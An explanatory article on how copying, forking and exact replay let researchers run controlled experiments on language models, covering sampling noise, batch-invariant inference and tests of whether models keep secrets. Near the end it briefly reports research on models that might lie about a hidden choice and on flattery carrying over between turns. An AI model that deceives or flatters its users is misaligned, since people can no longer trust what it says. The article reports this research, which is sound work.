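# Experimental control with AI subjects that humans and animals do not allow

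## Why copying a subject changes what an experiment can show

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a set of numbers, called weights, that the program uses to predict how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in conversation. Since a trained model is a file, anyone who has it can copy it exactly, take a conversation back to an earlier moment, or run the model thousands of times from the same point. With enough computing power, they can also train it again on different data.

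Researchers increasingly study AI models the way psychologists study people and biologists study animals, by putting the model in a situation and recording what it does. Nobody can copy or rewind a person or a rat, and many experimental designs in psychology and biology are ways to work around this limitation.

### One subject, two treatments

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the example of a fourth grader who could spend a year on a new arithmetic programme or on the standard one, with a test at the end. Whichever programme the child follows, the score under the other one never comes into existence. Holland writes u for the unit (here the child), t for the treatment and c for the control condition. Y_t(u) is the score the child would get after t, and Y_c(u) the score the same child would get after c. The effect of the treatment on this child is the difference:

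Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

An experimenter can observe either term but never both, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Waiting a year and trying the other programme does not solve the problem. Imbens and Rubin define a unit as an object or person at a particular point in time, so the child next year is a different unit from the child this year.

Yet people infer causes from single cases all the time. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on has little doubt about what the switch did. Holland's explanation is that such inferences lean on assumptions, and he names three that would license a direct comparison:

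- **Temporal stability:** the response to the control condition does not depend on when the experimenter applies it.
- **Causal transience:** going through the control condition and being measured leaves nothing behind that would alter the later response to the treatment.
- **Unit homogeneity:** two units respond alike, so that Y_t(u₁) = Y_t(u₂) and Y_c(u₁) = Y_c(u₂). The experimenter can then treat one, leave the other alone, and take Y_t(u₁) − Y_c(u₂) as the effect.

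These assumptions are reasonable for light switches and much laboratory equipment. They fail for the fourth grader, who grows older, remembers last year's fractions and has no exact double in the class. Inbred and cloned animals come closer to being doubles. Holland points out that even in the laboratory, preparing two samples until they look identical makes homogeneity plausible but does not prove it.

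Research on people and animals therefore mostly estimates an average effect rather than individual effects. The experimenter assigns subjects to t or c at random, which makes the assignment independent of everything else about them, and compares the two group means. With enough subjects, the difference approaches the average causal effect, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c). But this average may not match the effect on any individual subject. A programme that raises half the children's scores by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten has an average effect of zero. Holland points out that if the question is about one particular unit, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant.

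### What fixes a model's reply

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the program runs all the text so far through the weights and gets a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A component called the sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

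So three things go into a reply. The weights stay as training left them while the model is in use. The context is all the text the model has in front of it at a given step: instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever it has already written of its answer. The random draws settle which of the likely tokens actually appears. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, give the same list, with the proviso that nobody is intervening inside the model while it runs. In symbols,

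reply = f(weights, context, draws)

and once all three have definite values, nothing is left to vary.

Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "purple" 0.4. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "blue" if the number is below 0.6 and "purple" otherwise. With these probabilities, a draw of 0.35 always yields "blue". If a change in the context lowers the probability of "blue" to 0.3, the same draw yields "purple". Because the draw was the same both times, the change in context caused the different output.

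*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name its favourite colour. In the original reply, the model names blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. In *resampling*, the experimenter keeps the same weights and the text up to "blue", then samples the rest of the reply again. The new reply in the example thanks the user for asking and wonders whether the user likes blue too. Repeating this many times shows how likely each continuation was from that point.

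The experimenter can also go back to the same point and change "blue" to "purple". Copying a conversation at a chosen moment and continuing the copies differently is called *forking*, and the result depends on whether the sampler reuses the original random draws. If it does, the reply keeps its shape and describes purple as the colour of lavender. If it makes new draws, the reply turns into thanks and a question about the user's own favourite. Someone who saw only the original reply and this one might conclude that the word "purple" makes the model chattier. But resampling produced the same chattiness with "blue" still in place. Both the context and the draws had changed, and the new draws were enough to explain the chattier reply.

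That leaves the weights. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, hold the prompt and the draws fixed and swap one model for another. They ask the reader to imagine comparing the accuracy of two models without knowing that they are identical copies. With separate draws the two will sometimes give different answers, and it can take a great many questions to become confident that they are equally good. With shared draws they agree on every question. For models that merely resemble each other the gain is smaller but follows a simple rule. If each answer gets a score, then

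variance of the difference with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of the two scores under shared draws

When two models tend to be right on the same questions under the same draws, the covariance is positive and sharing the draws removes noise. In tests on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, sharing draws let Corvelo Benz and colleagues reach the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. Experimenters can also create the difference in weights deliberately. They can give *matched copies* of one model further training that differs in a single respect, or train a model from scratch on an altered body of text (*controlled rearing*). If they hold the weights, context and draws fixed, the model produces the same output again (*exact replay*).

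### What becomes of Holland's assumptions

Copying a subject does not remove the Fundamental Problem. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) applies the problem to a model that has just answered a question about its favourite colour. An experimenter cannot go back and ask about food instead, but can ask about food on another occasion. This is the same reasoning as in the light-switch example and needs the same assumptions, though the two cases differ in how much has to be taken on trust.

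Homogeneity is easier to establish for copies of a model than for laboratory samples. Holland's laboratory scientists can only make their samples look alike in the respects they think of checking, whereas two copies of a model share every number used to produce the reply, and a computer can confirm this by comparing the files. Temporal stability also holds, because a stored file does not change over time. It holds less well for researchers who can reach a model only through a company's servers, since the company may change the weights or add hidden text to the context without telling them. Identical files also do not guarantee identical behaviour in practice. Beckers describes the model as deterministic only "at least approximately", even when the sampler always takes the most likely token.

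Models differ most from people in causal transience, meaning that an earlier test does not affect a later one. A person who has taken one version of a test remembers it when taking the next. Schulz and Scheuber use the term "fresh start" for a new conversation with nothing carried over, which clears the context but does not change the weights. If a system saves notes and reads them at the start of every conversation, a fresh start must exclude those too. In experiments on learning, the comparison copy must also share the training procedure's running statistics, and sometimes its store of past experience, because these shape the next update. Schulz and Scheuber argue that the copy then serves as "the machine's own earlier functioning, kept available", a baseline that clinicians would like to have for a patient but never do.

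Whether the draws also have to match is disputed. Chatzi and colleagues hold that asking what a model would have written under a different context means keeping the sampler's random draws the same. Beckers objects that reusing the draws, with the kind of sampler they recommend, favours continuations close to the original. That suits some purposes but hinders others, such as looking for a small change to a prompt that produces a very different answer. He proposes a simpler method, which is to run the model on the new prompt as often as necessary and treat the results as what might have happened. This works on commercial models whose samplers outsiders cannot control. It needs many runs, however, and becomes impractical when the range of possible outputs is very large, though not for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

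The two sides seem to be answering different questions. To learn how one particular run would have gone, an experimenter must hold the random draws fixed, because they are part of the unit being studied. The effect of a change of context on a model's behaviour is a shift in probabilities, which can be estimated with fresh draws in both conditions. Most behavioural experiments measure such shifts, so Schulz and Scheuber compare repeated runs and never single replies. The choice between shared and separate draws can affect more than the number of samples needed. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues ranked more than two models by pairwise preference, the two methods could yield different rankings even with unlimited samples.

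Averaging over repeated runs of a model differs from the averaging Holland warned about. A psychologist averages over different people, who may respond in opposite ways. With a model, the average is over the possible replies of one subject at one point in one conversation, which comes about as close to measuring an effect on one individual as an experiment can.

### Experiments that are impossible and experiments that are forbidden

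No existing technique can copy a person together with every memory, or return a person to the moment before a question. Raising a child on a chosen sample of language is possible but would be monstrous. Other experiments are merely impractical with people. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that a researcher can vary the instructions, context or stated motives given to a model, hold everything else fixed and observe the response as often as necessary, which is rarely feasible with human subjects. A patient laboratory with a large budget can do a little of this with volunteers, but it cannot make them forget the previous round.

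When an experiment would be unethical on humans, scientists have often used other species. In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott gives the example of recording from individual neurons, which neurophysiologists do in rats because it requires brain surgery. Rats are useful for studying vision because they have a visual system, but no other species has a communication system close enough to human language to answer psycholinguists' questions, such as what determines when children learn which words. Trott suggests that language models could fill part of that gap. If a model learns grammar from only as many words as a child hears, then the input is richer than defenders of innate grammar have supposed. Ordinary models cannot settle this question because they are trained on far more text than that. Trott puts a child's exposure at about 10 million words in the first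 ten years, compared with billions for GPT-3.

When an experiment on a model would be forbidden on humans, its results may still be partly checked against animal studies or case histories of children who grew up deprived of language. Findings from a forked conversation can't be checked against human data, because no data exist on what the same person would have said to two different questions at the same instant.

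### Studying the model and using it as a stand-in

In 2019, before the current chatbots, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues called in *Machine behaviour* for a field that would study intelligent machines as ethologists study animals. They took the idea of a science of artificial things from Herbert Simon's *Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Their questions came from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. They objected that AI systems were studied mostly by the engineers who had built them, and that engineers measure performance on set tasks. They argued that reading the source code could not replace observing the system, because even full access to the code often gives too little power to predict what the system will do. They distinguished within-machine studies, which compare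 one machine across conditions, from between-machine studies, which compare different machines in the same condition. For a language model, a within-machine study changes the context and keeps the weights fixed, while a between-machine study changes the weights and keeps the context fixed.

Thilo Hagendorff brought the approach to language models in *Machine Psychology* (2023), which proposed running psychological experiments on them as if they were participants. As interest in the idea grew, a larger team with members from Google DeepMind, the Helmholtz Institute for Human-Centered AI and TU Munich rewrote the paper in 2024, according to *New Publication* (2024), a notice from Hagendorff's institute at the University of Stuttgart.

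*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes two reasons researchers repeat human studies on AI systems: to find out whether the systems can replace human participants, and to learn about the systems themselves. If the results don't match human data, researchers looking for a replacement have a failure, but those studying the systems have still learned something about them.

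Models have a poor record so far as replacements for people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and found that models' answers diverged notably from people's. This happened even with CENTAUR, which was trained specifically on human responses from psychology. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated participants sometimes reproduce the direction of a human effect but reproduce its size much less reliably. Agreement scores on individual tests tended towards the extremes, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1, so success on one set of findings is weak evidence of success on another.

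Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in one. Most had a control that human psychiatry lacks, an identical copy that had not gone through the experience in question. None had ruled out that the model was extrapolating from its training text, which is full of descriptions of how distressed people behave. When GPT-4 scores high on an anxiety questionnaire after reading an account of an ambush, comparing it with a copy that has read no such account can show that the story raised the score. The comparison cannot show whether anything in the model resembles anxiety in a person.

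## Exact replay: repeating a run with the same random draws

The same weights, context and random draws should produce the same reply every time. The easiest way to test this is to remove chance. Most samplers have a temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the likelier tokens more strongly. At 0, it always picks the likeliest token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

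Repeating a run at temperature 0 often does not reproduce its output. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at this setting gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights.

The three-part formula leaves out the machine that does the arithmetic. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, give a fuller version:

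output = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt and s is the seed, a number from which the software generates all the random draws. M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, meaning the serving software, its version, the type of chip and how several chips share the work. T is a set of values, chosen in advance, that decide which routine the software uses for each calculation. B is the state of the batch, which includes the other requests the server is handling at that moment. An experimenter who runs the server can fix every variable except B, which changes from second to second. Exact replay therefore needs a system whose output is the same for every value of B, a property engineers call batch invariance.

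### How other people's requests change a reply

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds the other 4 and gets 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, describes a program that added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer than three decimal digits, and they compute many long sums for every token they write.

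For a given set of requests, the operations that produce a model's text add their numbers in a fixed order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics chip, gave exactly the same result every time. He rejects the common explanation for the varying order, which is that the chip's many cores work in parallel and the chip adds up their results in whatever order they finish.

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch because this is faster, and the set of requests varies from one run to the next. The server's software decides how to divide up each sum partly by the size of the batch. In a large batch, one core can do a whole sum for one request. In a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the software may split the sum among several cores and add the partial totals at the end. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, so a user who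 sends one prompt at a busy hour and again at a quiet one can get two different results, even though none of the other users' text has leaked into the reply.

Besides the batch, how much of the text the model reads rather than writes can change the numerical results. Xin and colleagues point out that the software groups its sums differently when a model reads 100 tokens and writes 50 than when it reads all 150. If an experimenter pastes the first half of a transcript back in and lets the model continue, the model may therefore start from slightly different numbers than it had at that point in the original run.

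Most of these differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is usually much more probable than the next. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. On one hardware set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After that word, the two runs had different contexts, so the rest of their text could differ too.

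To measure how much a model's output varies between identical requests, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines that compute the model's sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

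### Why reasoning models diverge more

A one-word difference can matter a great deal in a long calculation, even though the one about Feynman's birthplace was harmless. Yuan and colleagues tested two ordinary models and two reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, while working towards an answer. They ran each model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two ordinary models, the standard deviation of accuracy was below two percentage points.

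Reasoning models write much longer answers, which gives them more chances to hit a near tie, and Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between their top two tokens was often tiny. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point across the set-ups. Only 2.2% did when the team switched from BF16 to FP32, a 32-bit format. Higher precision makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change which token is chosen, even though the order of the sums can still vary. But it doubles memory use and running time. A compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32 used 34% less memory than FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

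Above temperature 0, rounding adds to the variation that sampling already causes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding can significantly affect the text, though less so for models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 and for models that write short answers. Researchers who compare averages can reduce this variation by doing more runs, but averaging doesn't help them reproduce a particular run. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model's average score on the 30 problems had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. At 64 runs, the 32-bit format did no better than BF16, which suggests that much of the remaining spread was ordinary sampling variation.

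### The price of repeatability in 2026

A job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 with the first version of He's new routines, and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. SGLang also let users set a seed for each request, which made runs above temperature 0 repeatable too.

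Commercial operators still had little reason to adopt this. *LLM-42* (2026) showed that if one user in a batch asked for a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and throughput fell by 56%. According to the paper, repeatability remained largely a tool for debugging and verification because fast routines would have to be developed separately for each model and type of chip.

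Exact replay now slows models down much less than it did. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model that used batch-invariant routines in training and use from the start, with minimal loss of speed. In November, *BlockLock* (2026) reported that keeping the shape of the batch constant added only 5.4% to 6.9% to running time, whereas batch-invariant routines more than doubled it. Xin and colleagues kept the fast routines and fixed only the values through which the batch affects which routine runs. With standard SGLang, a change in server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their system removed the dependence on the batch and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. Seeded runs of a 70-billion-parameter model on four chips produced identical outputs in different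 batches.

These guarantees hold only for a given combination of hardware and software, so upgrading either can change the output. Support is also uneven. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the manual page for another popular serving program, lists the feature as in beta and requiring fairly recent NVIDIA chips. Still, a researcher with an open-weight model and a private server can now get exact replay fairly easily.

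Customers of closed models cannot replay a run exactly. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic" and a fingerprint that shows when the company has changed its systems. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, replies can occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* page, which covers the same two controls, calls some variation in this case "not uncommon". These partial controls are also disappearing. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and omitted it from another. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), requests that set a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

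A temperature setting can be ignored without an error message to alert the researcher. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, the program requested temperature 0 on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting and reject it when a request goes directly to OpenAI. The experiment sent its requests through an intermediary called OpenRouter, which accepted them, but the setting had no effect.

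### What would this very run have been?

Repeating a run unchanged shows that the experimenter has control over it. The more interesting experiment changes one input and keeps the draws. For this, researchers mostly use a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. Instead of drawing one number for each choice, the sampler draws a separate piece of noise g for every word in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the largest total:

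chosen word = the word w with the largest ln p(w) + g(w), where g(w) = −ln(−ln u(w))

Each u(w) is a random number between 0 and 1, and the formula for g gives the noise a Gumbel distribution. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a sampler adds independent noise in this way, the noise must have this distribution for each word to be chosen with exactly its assigned probability. All the randomness in the run is now in a list of numbers that the experimenter can save and reuse.

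Suppose someone asks a model how to get to the airport, and the model has written "Take the". To keep the sums short, assume there are only three possible next words. The experimenter records the noise, then edits the question to add that the traveller has two large suitcases.

| Word | Probability | ln p | Recorded noise | Total | Probability with suitcases | ln p | Total with same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
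| train | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.20 | −0.49 | 0.6 | −0.51 | **−0.31** |
| bus | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.10 | **−0.10** | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.20 |
| car | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.40 | −1.21 | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.80 |

In the original run, the model chose "bus" even though "train" was more likely, because "bus" happened to get a high noise value. When the question mentions the suitcases and the noise stays the same, the model chooses "train". With fresh draws, it would choose "train" 60% of the time, "car" 30% and "bus" 10%. A company needs those percentages to decide whether its chatbot should ask about luggage, while a traveller who struggled onto the bus needs the replay to find out whether mentioning the suitcases would have helped.

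Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model's weights. One edit changed GPT-2 XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They had the original model continue 500 opening phrases from Wikipedia, few of which had anything to do with museums, and worked out what the edited model would have written with the same random draws. A typical continuation changed by 10% to 15%, whereas nearly all would have stayed the same if the edit had affected only the Louvre. With fresh draws, the continuations would have differed anyway, and changes this small would have been hard to detect. In sentences about the Louvre, the edit changed more than the city. In one original, the museum was founded in Paris in 1308 by a Bernard le Gendre, and in the replay it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

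The size of such differences can overstate the edit's effect. Each random draw is tied to a position in the text, so once the replayed version gains or loses a word, the later draws apply to different parts of the sentence. One early change can therefore make the rest of the text diverge, even if the edit had no further effect.

### The answer depends on the sampler

Ravfogel and colleagues had not saved the noise from the original runs, so they inferred it by sampling from the noise values that would have produced the observed words. In the airport example, someone who knows only that the model wrote "bus" can do the same to get a probability for each answer instead of a single answer. These probabilities depend on how the sampler works.

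The one-number sampler from the previous section gives different answers. If it lists the words in the order train, bus, car, then "train" covers draws from 0 to 0.5, "bus" 0.5 to 0.8 and "car" the rest. Since the run produced "bus", the draw was between 0.5 and 0.8. With the suitcases, "train" covers draws up to 0.6, "bus" 0.6 to 0.7 and "car" the rest. Each word now covers a third of the range from 0.5 to 0.8, so the three are equally likely. If "bus" moves to the front of the list, the original draw must have been below 0.3, and the replay with the suitcases cannot produce "car".

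| Given that the original run said "bus", how likely is each word with the suitcases? | train | bus | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 41% | 33% | 25% |
| One number, order train–bus–car | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One number, order bus–train–car | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Fresh draws | 60% | 10% | 30% |

All these samplers choose "bus" 30% of the time without the suitcases and 10% of the time with them, so we couldn't distinguish them with any number of ordinary runs. More generally, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same effect for every intervention but give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case.

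The table also shows how much replay favours the original text, which is Beckers's objection. The probability of "bus" rises from 10% to 33%. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel noise always raises the probability of the word that first appeared. Chatzi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because under their method another word can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's.

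When the model runs on the experimenter's own server, the sampler's code settles the dispute, because its sampling method determines what that run would have been. The answer still depends partly on an engineering choice, since reordering a list of words could change it without changing the model. If the text came from an unknown sampler or a person, nobody can check the assumed noise model. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) inferred noise for essays by school and university students, as if a language model had written them, and replayed it with instructions to aim for a different mark. The revisions hit the intended mark more often than those from three other methods, and on one of the two sets of essays they also stayed closest to the originals. This makes the technique useful for teaching, but it gives no reason to think that the student would have written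 the revised essay.

### Models and surroundings that change

Anyone who keeps the weights, the software and a suitable machine can repeat a run years later, but researchers who rent a model from a company depend on what the company keeps available. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with commercial models, lists unannounced model updates and replaced calculation routines among the threats to its results. Its remedies were to run the compared conditions on the same day, request a dated version of the model where available, and repeat the work on a model with public weights. Same-day runs protect a comparison from slow changes but do not ensure that it can be repeated later.

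Dated versions do not last either. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, a year after the date in the model's name. Requests to it now return an error, though researchers can apply for continued access. At the end of September, the company gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also restricts changes to a conversation's history in its newest models. If a researcher edits an early message to Claude Fable 5.2 and sends back the reasoning the model produced later, the service rejects the request. Researchers therefore cannot change the question and keep the original reasoning in place.

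Many models now work as agents that send commands to other programs and act on the results. The experimenter can save an agent's random draws but not those of a live website or a telephone network. Saved web pages help only while the agent makes the same requests as before. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied an agent that configures a mobile network and asked what would have happened if the operator had given it a different instruction. They replayed the agent with its recorded random draws and used a simplified simulator to infer how the network would have behaved. Their estimates of data speed had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the agent on the full network with the new instruction. Their estimates of delay also improved. They could measure these errors only because the "real" network was a more detailed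 simulation, which they could run again from the same random seed.

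## Copying a conversation midway and asking each copy a different question

An experimenter needs only the text of a conversation so far to fork it, whereas exact replay requires control over the random draws, which companies rarely give to outsiders. If the experimenter then asks each copy a different question, no answer can affect another.

Survey researchers know what happens without this option. In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked half its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then asked them the same about Al Gore. The other half heard about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the shares who said yes:

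| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question, before people had judged the other man, but by only 3 points in answers to the second. Such order effects do not always appear. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found none when they asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity.

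The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or giving different people the questions in different orders. In *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, the plan for a survey on how people value gains in health, the researchers randomise the order because earlier questions can teach, tire or steer respondents. Counterbalancing stops the order from favouring one question, but the effect remains in the averages. Averaged over both positions, Clinton gets 53.5% and Gore 64%, a lead of 10.5 points. To recover the 18-point lead, a pollster has to discard the answers to second questions and compare two different groups of people. With a model, the researcher can copy the conversation and ask each copy a different question first.

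### Earlier answers stay in the context

Models need this precaution too, because the context includes their earlier answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini played 1,144 invented people, filling in a whole questionnaire at once as each of them. Up to 14% of these personas changed their answer when the researchers repeated the questionnaire in the same order, and up to 32% did when the questions were shuffled.

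Forking can measure this carry-over as well as prevent it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote in the model's first answer, "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and then compared the log-odds of a "Yes" to the second question (the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No"):

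carry-over = log-odds after a first "Yes" − log-odds after a first "No"

The two copies differed in only one token, so that token accounts for the whole difference between their second answers. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer made the same answer to the second question more likely in some cases and the opposite answer more likely in others. Armstrong traced most of this effect to one pattern in each model's internal activity. Removing the pattern left at most 17% of the effect in every model.

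What happened before the fork can still affect every copy's answer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held the question fixed and varied what a Llama model had done just before it. Earlier refusals and flattery tended to carry over to the new answer, while made-up facts carried over much less. Because all copies share such influences, comparing them is still fair, but the result may not hold for a conversation that began differently.

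### Thinking of a number

Forking can test whether a model that claims to have a secret really has one. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of 20 questions makes up each answer to fit the previous ones, without ever picking an object. To test this, the player asks at the end of the game what the object was, then uses the button that some chatbots have for regenerating a reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, which would not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

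Later experiments asked each copy of the conversation about a different candidate for the secret, instead of regenerating answers to the same question. If the model had settled on a secret before the conversation was copied, exactly one copy should say yes.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In every conversation, the model then confirmed in the same words that it had thought of a number. The next message asked whether the number was 1 in 200 conversations, whether it was 2 in another 200, and so on up to 10. The text was identical up to that message, so these were in effect 2,000 copies of one conversation.

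An honest model that has already picked a number says yes to 4 exactly when its number is 4. The probability of a yes to each number is therefore the probability that the model picked it, and

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had a total of 0 because they denied every number every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a total of 0.64, and the largest Llama model had 1.195. Two models came close to 1, the smallest Llama with 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085.

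A model could have a total near 1 without having picked a number, for example by saying yes to each of the ten numbers a tenth of the time. GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. When Huang and colleagues changed the range to 1 to 3, GPT-4o's total rose to 2.18, so on average it said yes to more than two of the three numbers. With a range of 1 to 20, its total fell to 0.08. An honest player with a number in mind would have a total of 1 in both cases.

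### Where the secret would have to be

A total far from 1 could also come from a model that picked a number and lied about it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) narrows this possibility. A model's internal state depends on the text so far, so runs with the same text up to the question have the same state at that point, and one cannot hold a 7 while another holds a 3. If their answers to the same question differ, the difference comes only from sampling the answer. A model could still hold the same number in every run, but then its honest answers should all agree.

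Shkolnikov showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. In another version, the instructions named option 8 as the secret choice. The models then gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option, which shows that they could keep track of a secret once there was one in the context.

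In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a whole game. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Suppose the board has six blanks and the player has wrongly guessed S and R, so "planet" and "puzzle" both fit. The player now asks whether there is an N.

- If the secret is "planet", the host must say yes with probability 1.
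- If the secret is "puzzle", the host must say yes with probability 0.
- A host with nothing to go on except the conversation says yes with the same probability in both cases, because the conversation is the same.

A probability cannot be both 1 and 0, so the host must get at least one of the two cases wrong, even with added randomness. The host could write the word into the conversation, but then the player would see it.

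The theorem is slightly stronger than this proof supports. The proof shows that such a host fails for at least one secret, so it cannot choose freely from a dictionary. A model that used "planet" in every game would never contradict itself, even without storing the word, because it could arrive at "planet" again on every turn. Real models also favour particular words. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave "planet" most often, and its smaller version favoured "python".

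### Hangman with five candidates

To test models, Baldelli and colleagues wrote a simple program that played Hangman against them. After four turns, they split the game into six copies. They asked one copy to reveal the secret word, and asked each of the other five whether the secret was a particular word. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that fitted the board. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. It failed automatically if it had given the word away earlier.

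Each model played 50 games under each of three conditions. The first was ordinary chat, where a reasoning model's chain of thought disappears after each turn. In the second, the researchers kept all of it but hid it from the player. In the third, they discarded it but kept a short private note, which the model updated after every turn.

| Games passed | Ordinary chat | All reasoning kept | Short private note |
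|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The models could play the game when they had somewhere to keep the secret word. Four existing memory systems for chatbots did not provide a place for it, and models using these systems passed between 0% and 14% of games. The systems mostly save facts from the conversation, such as which letters the player has guessed, and the word had never been in the conversation.

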